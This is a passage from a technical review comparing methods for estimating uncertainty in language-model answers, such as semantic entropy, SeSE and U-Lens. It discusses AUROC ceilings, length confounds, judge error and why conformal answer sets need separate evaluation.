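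The second reason is that even the exact entropy would not reveal every error, because varied answers can all be right and identical answers can all be wrong. Confident mistakes put a ceiling on what any score based on counts can achieve. Suppose the sample is unanimous for 30% of the wrong answers and 70% of the right ones. Every score in the table gives a unanimous sample its lowest value. At best, then, the other 70% of wrong answers outrank every right answer. The unanimous wrong answers tie with the unanimous right ones, which counts half, and lose to the rest. The AUROC can't exceed

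$$0.7+\tfrac12(0.3\times0.7)=0.805$$

Information that distinguishes one unanimous sample from another can raise this limit, but a better estimate of missing mass can't. Evidential semantic entropy uses the string probabilities, while $U_{\text{EigV}}$ and kernel language entropy use the entailment classifier's probabilities or labels, which can differ even among answers in the same class.

The results for the hybrid entropy support this explanation. It ranked above the Chao-Shen estimate in both studies by McCabe, and the two differ only in samples where $U_{\text{EigV}}$ determines the coverage, such as some unanimous ones. The hybrid entropy's advantage therefore seems to come from the degrees of entailment rather than from a better estimate of what the model could have said but didn't.

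### Larger models and longer answers

Most of these tests used fairly small models and answers of a few words or a sentence. Zhao and colleagues included larger models when they tested SeSE, the method that sorts answers into a tree. They used ten answers per question and five datasets, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Kernel language entropy | SeSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
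| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama raises semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.15, which is more than any change of score does for either model. (The paper reports its gains as relative percentages, so its "15.3%" for Llama-3.1-8B is a rise from 0.63 to 0.73.)

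Part of SeSE's lead over kernel language entropy may come from the classifier, if only SeSE used GPT-5-mini to compare answers. The paper says both methods used the small classifier DeBERTa for this, but it also lists SeSE among the methods that used GPT-5-mini.

For long answers, Zhao and colleagues split texts by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash into 7,407 claims, about a quarter of them false, and scored each claim by how well the other sampled texts supported it. SeSE's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86, and that of an adapted discrete semantic entropy was 0.78 to 0.85. Asking the models to state their confidence in words gave only 0.52 to 0.68. Comparing samples can work well on long answers from capable models if each claim is scored rather than the whole text.

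*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for models that answer questions about images. Across 12 models, scores based on the meanings of several samples outperformed token-based scores by the widest margin on long, open-ended answers. They also require the most computation, since ten samples plus the answer take eleven times as much generation as the answer alone.

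### Reasoning models

Sampling looks less attractive for reasoning models. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested three of them, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks covering general knowledge, graduate-level subjects and olympiad mathematics. Unlike in the usual test, they graded an ordinary sample generated at each model's recommended settings.

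They noticed that wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, so a score may detect wrong answers only because it tracks length. To check, they sorted the responses into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results.

| Score | AUROC | AUROC among responses of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |
| Length of the response | 0.686 | 0.524 |
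| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average token entropy, one response | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |

The number of tokens in one response detected errors slightly better than semantic entropy computed from ten answers. After controlling for response length, semantic entropy scored only 0.001 higher than average token entropy, which requires no answers beyond the one the user already has.

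Braun and colleagues propose U-Lens, which multiplies the token entropy by a measure of how strongly the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning points towards words of doubt, such as "ambiguous", rather than words of certainty. U-Lens needs no reference answers or extra samples, but it does need access to the model's internal state.

The test's design may explain part of this result, because the single-response scores describe the graded response, while semantic entropy describes how much other responses vary. Semantic entropy may also do poorly here because, as Althoubi found, reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat the same mistake. P(True) is barely better than chance in this test, although it did well on Qwen3 in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

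### Do independent comparisons agree?

Most of the studies so far tested a method that their own authors had proposed, and that method usually came near the top. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared 21 existing methods on trivia, arithmetic and programming tasks. It used five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, with and without written reasoning. The two best scores overall were $U_{\text{EigV}}$ and a related score called Deg, which measures how dissimilar the answers are on average. This agrees with both rankings by McCabe. How well each method worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned first.

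Ou and colleagues also found that larger models get lower uncertainty scores. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it compares questions within one model. But a threshold chosen on a small model would flag fewer answers from a larger one, and the drop may have little to do with accuracy.

The mix of questions can also change how the scores rank. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 scores on questions with different sources of uncertainty. On Llama-3.1-8B, semantic density beat semantic entropy when the questions had a single source, with an AUROC of 0.872 to 0.807. When the test set combined three sources, semantic entropy was slightly ahead, at 0.785 to 0.781. On Gemma-3-12B, semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.804 with a single source to 0.707 on the combined set, where it was still the best of the 16 scores. Clear trivia questions with short answers therefore make scores look better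 than they would on the questions people actually ask, and are a poor guide to which score would do best on those.

### What the judge does to the numbers

The studies used judges as different as Llama-3-8B and GPT-5-mini, and judges make mistakes. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers that the judge marks wrong really are wrong, and a share $b$ of those it marks right really are right. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, then on average

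$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}-\tfrac12=(a+b-1)\big(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\big)$$

With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and a true lead of 0.02 as 0.016. Random mistakes therefore bias the measured AUROC towards 0.5, although they don't favour one score over another. This is one reason not to compare AUROCs from different studies.

A judge's mistakes can also change the ranking of the scores if they correlate with a score, for instance through answer length. McCabe and Huang repeated their test with a judge that gave only yes-or-no verdicts and got much the same results. This suggests the verdict format mattered little, but the two automatic judges could still share a bias.

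Sampling error also makes small differences between scores unreliable. In the tests of evidential semantic entropy, which used 500 questions, the published margins were mostly between ±0.02 and ±0.04. On TriviaQA with the tuned Falcon-40B, evidential semantic entropy scored 0.804 and semantic entropy scored 0.786, each with a margin of about 0.03. Both were tested on the same questions, so the difference between them is more certain than those margins suggest. Even so, a lead of 0.02 on one dataset is weak evidence that one score is better, and a lead of 0.001 is no evidence of that.

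### Why answer sets need a separate comparison

These rankings can't meaningfully include conformal prediction, because AUROC measures how well a score ranks questions by whether the model's best answer is wrong. Conformal results instead describe how often a set contains the correct answer, how large the sets are and, for methods like CPQ, how many sets need the everything-else label.

Calibration fixes coverage in advance, even for random scores with an AUROC of 0.5, so coverage can't replace AUROC. Set size can't replace AUROC either, because it changes with the target coverage and the number of samples, and no formula converts it to an AUROC.

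The two kinds of test also count different things as failures. Suppose that in the ten-answer sample A is wrong and B is correct. The model's best answer is probably A, so the usual test counts this as an error to detect. The conformal test counts it as a success if the set contains both A and B. Azizi's AUROC of 0.55 for the Good-Turing estimate is for detecting a third kind of failure, in which the correct answer is missing from all 50 samples, so it isn't comparable with the figures of 0.7 and 0.8 here.

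Many of the scores can't be used to build an answer set. Semantic entropy, for example, gives one number for the whole question. That number can help decide whether to trust the model's answer, but it doesn't rank the options, so it can't be used to decide whether B should enter the set before E.
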